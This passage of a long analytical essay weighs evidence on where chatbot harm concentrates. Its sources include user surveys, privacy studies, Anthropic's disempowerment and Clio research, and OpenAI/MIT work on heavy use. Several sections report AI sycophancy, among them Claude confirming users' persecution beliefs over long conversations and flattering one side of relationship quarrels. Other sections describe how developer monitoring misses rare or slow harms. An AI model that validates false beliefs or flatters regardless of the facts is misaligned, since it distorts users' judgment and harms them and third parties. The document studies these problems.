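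The 8% is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations by hand and judged that the model had correctly flagged 69 of the 100 that revealed something private and wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 that revealed nothing private. Those error rates can't hold for the whole collection, because a 14% rate of false flags would have put the total above 8% even if nobody had revealed anything private. The hand-checked sample, which the researchers had stratified, must have differed from the rest, and the true share could be well above or below 8%.

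Shared conversations are also not typical. People presumably share a recipe or a piece of code more readily than a conversation about their marriage, so private conversations may contain more personal details. But details in an unshared conversation reach the company that runs the chatbot, not the whole internet. Mollaeefar and colleagues also could not tell whether anyone had misused the details they found. Disclosure alone counts as a harm only if the loss of privacy is itself a setback to someone's rights, apart from any fraud or embarrassment that may follow.

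Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, simulated conversations instead of using real users' data. One model played a person with a profile drawn from a national health survey, and another played a chatbot offering support. A model that was not given the profile then read each of the 240 conversations and guessed 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and how depressed they were. It recovered about a third of the average profile with one guess per fact, and 41% with three. In 239 of the conversations, it identified at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health.

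That last number is less remarkable than it looks, since people who come to talk about their mental health will naturally reveal something about it. The invented users were also unusually forthcoming, revealing how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, whereas patients in a set of real counselling transcripts did so in 27%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably overestimates how much real users reveal about their mental health and underestimates how much they reveal about things like their age and sex.

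Severely distressed users revealed no more than mildly distressed ones, and the length of the conversation made little difference. If real users behave similarly, they reveal about as much in a short chat on a mildly bad day as they do in a crisis. Mollaeefar and colleagues found a stronger link with length. The model flagged 20% of the conversations longer than 15,000 characters, and in those conversations 60% of the private details came in the final quarter. Users have more room to reveal something in a long conversation, but that would not explain why the details cluster at the end. The third view may therefore account for part of the privacy problem.

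### What users report

Asking people whether a chatbot has harmed them seems the most direct way to find diffuse harm. Wang and Kantarcioglu write at the start of their review that 60% of Americans had used chatbots for information and advice, and that 10% of users said following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them.

*How People Use & Trust ChatGPT in 2025* (Winston, 2025) is a blog post about a survey by Winston's employer, Express Legal Funding, which gives accident victims money while they wait for their legal cases to finish. In March 2025, the company asked 100 American adults nine questions through SurveyMonkey. Sixty had followed ChatGPT's advice or used its information, and six of them (10%) reported that it had caused problems or a bad result. The rate was 13.3% among women and 6.7% among men, or about four women and two men.

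The sixty were probably not a random sample of users, and even if they had been, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 5 to 20%. A Pew Research Center survey from about the same time found that only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, so a poll in which 60% had acted on its advice must have reached an unusual group. Wang and Kantarcioglu's summary leaves out the sample size, which makes the figure look more impressive.

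A larger and more recent survey found a higher rate. The polling firm Opinium questioned 2,000 British adults in July 2026 for *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), by the price-comparison service Uswitch. Of the 837 who had turned to AI for advice, 23% said a chatbot had at some point given them wrong advice that caused a real problem, 64% said none had, and 13% were unsure. Uswitch scaled the 23% up to 5.4 million people.

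The most common problem was embarrassment or upset, which 30% of the affected group reported. A quarter reported a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. The estimate that 1.3 million people had lost money rests on about 48 respondents, none of whom had to say how much. The question also set no time limit, so the answers don't give a yearly rate. And people may blame the chatbot for a decision they would have made anyway.

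*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results that seem to contradict this but may be compatible with it. The survey covered 960 American adults in August 2025, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of the users among them recalled a good experience with generative AI and no bad one. Bad experiences include much more than wrong advice that caused a real problem, so one would expect more people to report them. But both findings could be true if a quarter of users had run into trouble, because "most" could be any share above half. In Uswitch's survey, too, 64% of respondents had no problem to report.

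The samples also differ. Li and colleagues describe theirs as a convenience sample highly familiar with AI, and 57% of the users in it considered themselves proficient. Proficient users may catch more errors before acting on them, or they may be enthusiasts who forget bad answers.

All three surveys miss problems that people didn't notice. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based." Someone who believes that will seldom report an error, even if they receive many. People will seldom report flattery either, because someone whom a chatbot has talked out of apologising will remember a helpful conversation about what the other person did wrong. So the surveys may overstate the harms that people recognise and understate the ones that the second view is mainly about. They still suggest that recognised problems are common. Even if Uswitch's figure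 were five times too high, about one in twenty advice-seekers would have had a problem they recognised.

### Is a small effect a harm, and does it last?

Even with better numbers, the argument would depend on further assumptions, including that a slight change in someone's judgment harms them. The imagined disputes offered a standard for assessing such a change, because strangers had judged the behaviour to be wrong. They had heard only one side, but it was the side of the person they condemned. In the live chats, nobody had decided who was at fault. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a chatbot that made them less eager to apologise may have helped them.

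Defenders of the second view can reply that the endorsing chatbot took the user's side regardless of the facts. Such advice is right only by luck, and when it is wrong, part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never sees the conversation. Participants still often described such a chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and people who think they have heard a neutral opinion may stop looking for one.

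Cheng and colleagues measured the effect only straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether it lasts. They cite earlier research in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so effects of this general kind can persist. But in that research, the AI used evidence to argue against what people believed. The effect of an AI agreeing with people may wear off sooner, or it may last longer because agreement doesn't provoke resistance.

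If the effect of sycophantic validation wears off within a day, someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel twice a year would be slightly more stubborn than usual for only two days, while someone who asks every evening would be that way all the time. Researchers have found such validation in real conversations as well as in experiments, and the damage would then be concentrated among people who seek it often. A good part of the harm would therefore fit the third view rather than the second. But a brief effect can still have lasting results if the person sends an angry message before it fades.

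### Compared with what?

A chatbot's poor advice may still be better than what the person would otherwise have had. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with strangers, who have no reason to spare anyone's feelings, but many people take their quarrels to a friend because the friend will agree with them. The experiment with labelled replies supports this objection, since flattery had the same effect whether participants believed it came from a person or from an AI. How often each source flatters therefore matters, and these experiments did not measure that for friends. Chatbots are also available at any hour and for as long as the user wants to talk, so even if they flattered no more often than a friend does, a user could get much more flattery from them.

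For people with legal problems, the alternative to a chatbot is often no advice at all. The British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026, of whom 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of those 1,428 (16%) had used a chatbot for help. Disputes about consumer purchases, housing and employment were especially common. The researchers concluded that such problems "largely fall outside the scope of legal aid", as quoted in Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. A chatbot that is right four times out of five may be well worth using for someone who cannot afford a solicitor, provided that a wrong answer does not make them miss a deadline.

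The lawyers in Charlotin's database, by contrast, could have searched an ordinary legal database, which may miss a case but does not make one up. For the lost-pension question, too, a web search would probably have led to the service that replaced the defunct one. The same error rate can therefore leave people who had a good alternative worse off and people who had none better off on balance. Any total that ignores this will overstate the harm, by an amount that depends on the share of users who, like the tenants, had no good alternative.

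### Setting benefits against harms

Users report far more good than harm. In Winston's poll, 42 of the 60 people who had used ChatGPT's advice or information said it led to a good result, seven times as many as reported a bad one. Uswitch asked people whether they had confided more or less in friends and family since they began turning to AI for personal advice. Nothing had changed for 59%, while 21% confided more and 16% confided less. That is not the pattern we would expect if chatbots were generally replacing human company. The people who now confide less may still be worse off, and the others' gains don't help them.

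Benefits of this kind affect whether chatbots do more good than harm overall, but they are less relevant to where the harm arises. If everyday use produced a thousand small harms and ten thousand small benefits, it could still be the largest source of harm, and a developer could still try to remove the harms and keep the benefits. The benefits matter more directly when removing the harms would also remove some of the benefits, for example if a chatbot that challenged people about their quarrels also put off those who needed encouragement to talk to anyone.

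Another reason to be cautious about user satisfaction is that participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated replies as higher quality when they made them more certain of themselves and less willing to make peace. If people generally judge chatbot advice this way, some of the good results in these surveys reflect effects that the second view counts as harm.

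## The case that harm clusters in personal, long and heavy use

If people rate advice more highly when it makes them surer of themselves, they will probably return for more, especially on subjects where they badly want to be right. The third view builds on this repeated use. It holds that harm clusters in long exchanges about subjects such as a marriage, an illness or a suspicion about the neighbours, where the user keeps asking and the chatbot keeps agreeing. It also holds that the harm falls mostly on people who use chatbots far more than others do.

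People who hold this view expect coding, cover letters and most other everyday use to cause little harm, even in total. If they are right, a developer could prevent much of the harm by focusing on a few percent of conversations.

Harm could cluster in personal use, in long conversations or in heavy use, and the evidence is best for personal use. These don't always occur together. A short question about a divorce is personal but neither long nor heavy use, and a programmer can consult a chatbot all day without discussing anything personal.

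### A week of conversations with Claude

Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for disempowerment potential. This is the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it actually does so.

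The study gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressuring them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they care more about the wildlife. Or it could distort their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their position, which they then send. The study counts the loss of a skill only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so it leaves out most of the harm from lost practice.

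Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. The table gives an example of each level, with frequencies from the summary Anthropic published alongside the paper.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Chatbot lets a wrong statistic pass (1 in 60) | Chatbot validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot (1 in 1,300) |
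| Distorted value judgments | User occasionally asks its opinion on values (1 in 70) | User asks to be told whether they are a good person (1 in 210) | User trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance (1 in 2,100) |
| Distorted actions | User asks whether to send a message now (1 in 47) | User regularly asks what to do about significant matters (1 in 113) | User hands over many decisions in several parts of life (1 in 6,000) |
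| *Factor:* authority projection | User calls it the expert on one subject (1 in 175) | User says it knows better than they do (1 in 8,500) | User submits to it as a master or a god (1 in 3,900) |
| *Factor:* attachment | User enjoys a pleasant routine (1 in 150) | User says it understands them better than anyone (about 1 in 500) | User no longer knows who they are without it (1 in 1,200) |
| *Factor:* reliance | User checks it out of habit (1 in 150) | User is distressed when it is unavailable (about 1 in 500) | User cannot get through the day without it (1 in 2,500) |
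| *Factor:* vulnerability | User is under stress but coping (1 in 40) | User is in acute distress or major upheaval (1 in 55) | User is in an acute crisis (1 in 300) |

Distortion of beliefs was the most common severe distortion, at a rate of 0.076%. The figures for authority projection look odd because severe cases outnumber moderate ones. In some of the conversations that the model flagged as authority projection, users required the chatbot to call them master, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

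Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualised" distortion, meaning signs in the conversation that the potential distortion had occurred. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgments. In the belief cases, users adopted a false belief and often appeared to act on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In the action cases, users typically sent a message that Claude had written or coached and then regretted it.

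All four factors were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential and with a higher chance that the potential was actualised. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because the same model rated the factors and the potential from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. For example, a user who says that the chatbot knows better than they do is projecting authority onto it, and is also close to letting it make their value judgments.

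### The riskiest topic and the largest number of cases

Topic made a large difference. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about society and culture or about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

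These rates show how risky a conversation on each topic is. Where most of the risky conversations occur also depends on how much people talk about the topic:

topic's share of flagged conversations = (topic's share of all conversations × topic's rate) ÷ overall rate.

Here "flagged" means rated moderate or severe. The next table gives the numerator per 100,000 conversations. Each of the three riskiest topics made up less than about 8% of the total, so their figures are upper limits.

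| Topic | Share of all conversations | Rate | Flagged per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | under 8% | 8% | under 640 |
| Society and culture | under 8% | 5% | under 400 |
| Health and wellness | under 8% | 5% | under 400 |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1% | 260 |
| Education and career | 38% | under 1% | under 380 |
| Software development | 40% | near 0% | few |

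(The shares add up to more than 100% because one conversation can cover several topics.)

If relationships and lifestyle made up 4% of conversations, the topic would produce 320 flagged conversations, only slightly more than business and finance, where a conversation is about an eighth as risky. At 2%, it would produce 160, fewer than business and finance.

The sizes of the groups that Sharma and colleagues analysed give a rough overall rate. The groups contained 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, 7,883 for distorted value judgments and 7,200 for distorted beliefs. The flagged conversations made up 1.9% of the sample if none belonged to two groups, or 0.9% if the two smaller groups lay entirely inside the largest. Relationships and lifestyle, at 4% of conversations, would therefore account for between 17% and 36% of the flagged ones.

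One result doesn't depend on my 4% assumption.

Conversations about relationships are flagged 8% of the time, four to nine times the overall rate, so flagged conversations do cluster by topic. It is uncertain whether the three riskiest topics contain most of them. If each made up 4% of conversations, together they would produce up to 720 flags, out of a total between about 880 and 1,880.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user, and found that about 6% were requests for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but the rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were about 3% of all guidance conversations, or about a third of the sycophantic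 ones. Spirituality had a higher rate but produced fewer cases because people asked about it less. Most of the cases outside relationships came from topics with lower rates.

The low rate for software is also partly due to the definitions. Sharma and colleagues first removed conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and they did not count help with technical tasks as distortion of actions. Those choices make sense for a study of personal autonomy, but a wrong answer about a pension or a faulty line of code could cost someone money and still score very low on these scales. The study therefore can't show that personal conversations do more harm than everyday errors.

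### How much use is personal?

The category "personal" would hardly identify a cluster of harm if it covered most chatbot use, and on a broad definition it comes close to doing so. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) put personal use at 42% of Claude conversations in February 2026, up from 35% in November 2025. Part of the rise may reflect student holidays, which reduced coursework, and an influx of casual users. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or roughly 39% across the week if every day counts equally.

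ChatGPT's share is higher. About 70% of queries had nothing to do with work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, which covered OpenAI's 2025 usage study. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* reported that the balance between work and other use followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

Outside researchers can check such figures when users donate their chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classified 55 to 64% of the conversations as personal, depending on the country. They recruited participants through a website for paid online tasks, so the sample has a smaller share of office workers than the general population, and probably a smaller share of work-related conversations.

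Most personal use, such as recipes, holiday plans and fan fiction, has little to do with the third view. Narrower definitions give much smaller shares. Users sought personal guidance in 6% of Claude conversations, and ITPro reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The category OpenAI calls "expressing", in which the user neither asks for information nor wants a task done, falls between the broad and narrow definitions. It made up 11% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants, it grew over three years from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more in every country. One study counts messages and the other conversations, but the growth suggests that the 11% figure may now be too low for some groups of users.

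The share also changes over the week. Anthropic found that at weekends people use Claude less for business letters and slides and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A developer who sampled only working days would underestimate how often people have the conversations that worry supporters of the third view.

### What happens in the long conversations

In most cases involving distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of severe cases in which users suspected that someone was persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches or social media posts as proof. The users took each confirmation as evidence and moved on to a larger conspiracy involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence services. Claude seldom questioned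 whether any of it was plausible. The chatbot usually agreed with what the user already believed and rarely invented claims outright.

The cases involving value judgments and actions mostly stayed level, with users returning to the same kind of question, such as whether a partner was manipulative or what to text someone they were dating. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Other users asked for reassurance about their health or relationships up to 200 times in slightly different words, and often admitted they could not stop. These users resemble the patient Sarma described, who asked ChatGPT about her aches up to 20 times a day.

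These descriptions show that long, repetitive conversations can go badly, but not how often long conversations do. A conversation with a hundred exchanges may end in a delusion, but it may also be ordinary work on a spreadsheet. Longer conversations also give the chatbot more chances to make a mistake and the rating model more chances to flag something, so flagged conversations would tend to be long even if every exchange carried the same risk. The escalation is better evidence because it suggests that later exchanges are riskier than earlier ones, at least where beliefs are concerned.

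Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

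To test whether training might reward conversations like these, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude and generated 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall, so the preference model neither encouraged such replies nor did much to discourage them.

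### The rise during 2025

In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues considered several explanations and could not choose between them.

Conversations about the riskiest topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and a change in the model's behaviour alone should have produced a sudden jump. Signs of vulnerability also increased, perhaps because users had become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

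The rise may also reflect a change in who gives ratings. Suppose 100 people rate their conversations in a month, 40 of them because Claude failed at a simple task, and five of the other 60 conversations show disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the number of simple failures, only 80 people give ratings, and the same five conversations make up 6.3% of the total instead of 5%. The rate has risen by a quarter without any conversation becoming more dangerous. The trend is therefore weak evidence that chatbots were doing more harm, though it doesn't suggest that the problem was fading by itself either.

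### Heavy users

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a few people accounted for many of the flagged conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed individual users. It combined an analysis of more than 3 million conversations with a four-week experiment.

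The first part of the study covered people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud, on at least one day. Classifiers searched their conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed a typical cue in less than 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

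As a rough calculation, if all these users had the same number of conversations, and nine tenths of them showed a cue in 1% of their conversations while the remaining tenth showed it in 20%, that tenth would account for 69% of the conversations with the cue (20 ÷ (20 + 9)). An average over all users would almost completely hide this group.

Even so, most of these very heavy users rarely showed any emotional cues. Over the study period, the cues mostly held steady or declined, although a small group of users showed more and more of them. In a survey, heavy users were only slightly more likely than randomly chosen users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did.

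Of the 2,539 people recruited for the experiment, 981 completed it. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days and answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and "problematic use" (roughly, compulsive use with bad consequences). On average, participants ended the study less lonely but also socialising less. The heaviest users fared worse. Those in the highest tenths by time spent using ChatGPT socialised significantly less than before and reported more dependence and problematic use.

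This is the most direct evidence for the "heavy" part of the third view, though it concerns modest changes in questionnaire answers rather than breakdowns. It also dates from the GPT‑4o period, and more than half of the recruits did not finish. Sharma and colleagues cite two later randomised trials of sustained chatbot use (Kirk and colleagues, 2025; Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), neither of which found lasting benefits for psychological health. That counts against the idea that regular personal conversations make up for their risks by improving well-being, but it does not show that they cause harm.

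### Potential is not harm

The disempowerment study mostly measures disempowerment that might happen, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They compare a chatbot with a doctor, who has great influence over what patients believe about their health and what treatment they get. Every consultation has disempowerment potential, but most do patients good. Likewise, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister may get a better message than they could have written, and may be glad they sent it.

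The actualised cases come closer to harm. They amount to about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about a fiftieth of those for actions. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because people who regret a message seldom return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also inflate the figures. The classifier for actualised distortion judged only conversations already rated moderate or severe, so wrongly flagging about one in ten of them would account for the whole 0.048% for beliefs. The researchers had checked it against only a handful of real examples, too few to rule out that error rate.

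Some actualised cases are also harmless or nearly so, such as cancelling a subscription because of a mistaken belief. Others involved lost money, legal trouble or broken relationships. These clearly meet the definition of harm used here, provided that the chatbot contributed to them rather than merely agreeing with a decision the user had already made.

The actualised cases also cluster by topic. According to Anthropic's summary, they make up about 0.65% of conversations about society and culture, 0.57% of those about relationships and lifestyle, and 0.34% of those about health, compared with less than about 0.1% for every other topic. Potential follows the same pattern, which suggests that it is related to harm, although the same model judged both.

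### The topic or the person?

People whose marriages are failing ask about relationships, and people frightened about their health ask about symptoms. The risk may therefore depend on the person rather than the topic, in which case the same user would be at risk whatever the conversation was about.

Phang and colleagues found a clear example of this kind of confusion. In ordinary use, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to use voice or text in an experiment, they found no clear evidence that speaking aloud draws people into emotional exchanges. The difference in ordinary use probably arises because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

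The experiment also assigned conversation topics at random. Some participants got a personal question each day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others got practical tasks, such as learning to budget, and a third group could talk about whatever they liked. After adjusting for time spent, the group with personal questions ended up lonelier than the group that chose freely, but less emotionally dependent and with less problematic use. These differences faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer. So personal topics alone did not worsen every outcome. But the experiment did not test conversations such as asking whether one's husband is a narcissist, which are very different from reflecting on a treasured memory.

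Anthropic's work on personal guidance provides some evidence that the subject of a conversation matters. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships. Users pushed back against its answers in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback were the only difference, however, the rate for relationship conversations would be about 11%. Part of the remaining gap may arise because Claude hears only one side of a quarrel, whoever the user is.

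Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships. In a test based on real conversations that had gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't be sure that the new training caused the drop, because much else changed between the two models. If it did, a developer can reduce the risk in a cluster without knowing whether it comes from the topic or the person. But sycophancy also fell on other subjects, which suggests that Claude tended to be sycophantic in all its advice, most visibly about relationships, as supporters of the second view would expect.

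### Cause or effect?

Lonely people may use chatbots more because they are lonely. Phang and colleagues found signs of this in their experiment, where participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Time spent using ChatGPT was more strongly correlated with a later decline in socialising (−0.217). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is less than 1% for the first pair and about 5% for the second.

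People who spent more time with ChatGPT socialised less at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had socialised at the start. Earlier isolation therefore doesn't fully explain the link, but something that happened during the month might. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer people and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers randomly assigned voices and conversation topics but let people decide how much to use ChatGPT, and no group went without it. Randomly limiting the time of people who already use chatbots heavily would be a better test.

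Loneliness and heavy chatbot use may also cause each other. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the full report on the same experiment, cites earlier research in which loneliness was both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. If the same is true of chatbots, reducing heavy use would help even some people whose loneliness came first.

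Time spent may be the wrong thing to measure. In a survey of people who use companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. The two were linked indirectly, through problematic use, which was highest among two groups labelled "fulfilled dependent users" and "lonely moderate users". A warning triggered by hours of use would probably miss many of the lonely moderate users.

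## What developers' own data leave out

Most evidence on how often chatbot conversations go wrong comes from the companies that run the chatbots, and the rates they publish are low. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. Sharma and colleagues, using Anthropic's data, found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. These rates alone don't show whether little goes wrong or the counting method misses most of what does.

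### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Anthropic studies its users with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain the five steps the tool uses to reduce up to millions of conversations to a list of topics with counts.

1. Extract features. Ordinary software counts simple things, such as the number of messages. A Claude model reads each conversation and adds others, such as a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
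2. Group conversations. The tool converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into a chosen number of groups.
3. Drop small groups. A group survives only if it contains a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of different accounts.
4. Summarise. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details. It then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
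5. Check for private details. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains something private.

In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, one user asked how to add a father to the video game Minecraft. Clio summarised the request, grouped it with similar ones and filed it under help with video game development.

The privacy protections seem to work. When Tamkin and colleagues tested them on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private details in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so expense is a poor reason for developers to publish little.

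### What the accuracy figures cover

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on topics they had chosen. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about troubling subjects, such as making illegal drugs or performing dangerous medical procedures at home, its accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such conversations, which made the test material worse, and partly to overlapping categories.

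Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the most harmful ones.

All these figures describe what conversations were about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original tests did not validate Clio's judgments of how the model behaved or how the user felt. The 94% figure therefore can't support a claim that Claude rarely flatters people.

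Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against a human's, and more than 95% fell within one level. That is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). Conversations rated mild for distorted beliefs were about four times as common as those rated moderate. If the model had rated one in ten truly mild cases a level too high, those errors would account for more than 40% of the moderate ratings. Moderate cases rated too low would offset this a little, but there are fewer of them.

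Clio's errors can also exaggerate harm. According to Anthropic's guidance, if a researcher asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will produce one, even where it behaved well. The instructions for naming groups encourage clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic advises researchers to estimate how common something is with a classifier that has fixed categories, and to use the group descriptions only as illustrations.

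Sharma and colleagues worked this way. Their percentages come from a classifier, but their accounts of users with persecution beliefs come from descriptions of groups of conversations. These descriptions may be more extreme than a typical conversation in the group.

### What drops out along the way

Removing small groups protects people with unusual problems by leaving those problems out of the published data. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a similar process on 3,000 invented conversations containing planted email addresses and other identifying strings. When the group summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 groups with planted strings leaked at least one. Mehta stopped the leaks by blanking out identifying strings and dropping every group with fewer than 25 conversations, but this reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The dropped groups held only about 7%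 of the planted strings, and so probably about 7% of the conversations. A cut-off like this can therefore remove two fifths of the subjects with little effect on the totals.

With a minimum group size of 25, a study of 250,000 conversations cannot show any group that makes up less than one conversation in 10,000. A kind of breakdown that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in the sample, too few to be reported. ChatGPT users send 2.5 billion messages a day. If they average five messages per conversation, the same rate would mean about 5,000 cases a day. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, however serious.

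Anthropic can see more than it publishes. For safety investigations, it runs Clio without the cut-offs or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Researchers can also use a classifier to count uncommon cases without grouping them, as Sharma and colleagues did when they found distorted actions in about 270 of 1.5 million conversations (0.018%).

Slow changes are harder to detect because the tool treats every conversation as if a different person had written it. Sharma and colleagues typically rate a conversation as having moderate potential for distorted actions only if the user asks what to do at least three times. Someone who asks three times about a boyfriend in one afternoon's chat can meet that standard, but someone who asks once in a new chat every evening for three months may never meet it, despite handing over far more decisions.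 Adam Raine's parents describe thousands of chats over several months. A random sample would probably have included very few of them, with nothing to link one to the next.

Privacy is again part of the reason. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so when Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend over 2025, they had to use conversations that users had rated. Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it harder to identify anyone by combining results. It writes that it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported research that followed people over time.

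Developers' own data don't show what happens after the chat. The person whom ChatGPT sent to the defunct Pensions Advisory Service may thank it and close the window, and the conversation will look like a success. Clio's usual summary makes this worse because it records what the user asked for, so the conversation would appear under help with pensions whether the answer was right or wrong.

A classifier could look for wrong answers instead, but it would need the correct answers for comparison. If it was trained on much the same text as the chatbot, it may make the same mistakes. Model-based studies are therefore likely to be better at detecting a user who believes they are a prophet than an outdated answer. This makes everyday use look harmless even if it isn't.

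### Which way the limits push the disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues' study has these limits and some others. The table shows whether each limit probably raises or lowers their estimates, and roughly by how much where that can be worked out from the published figures.

| Limit | Likely effect on the estimate | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Initial screen kept almost 90% of relevant conversations | Too low | About a tenth |
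| Screen removed users with malicious intent | Too low, especially for harm to other people | Unknown |
| Model rated each conversation alone | Too low | Unknown |
| Data came only from Claude's consumer product | Perhaps too low for ChatGPT | About 60%, from the amount of coding alone |
| Harm counted only if the user voiced it | Too low for actual harm | Up to fiftyfold for distorted actions |
| Ratings could be one level off | Probably too high for moderate potential | Over 40%, if one mild case in ten was placed too high |

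A smaller and cheaper model first screened the conversations for relevance. If it missed a tenth of the relevant ones at every level of severity, the true rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs would be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%, a difference too small to affect the argument.

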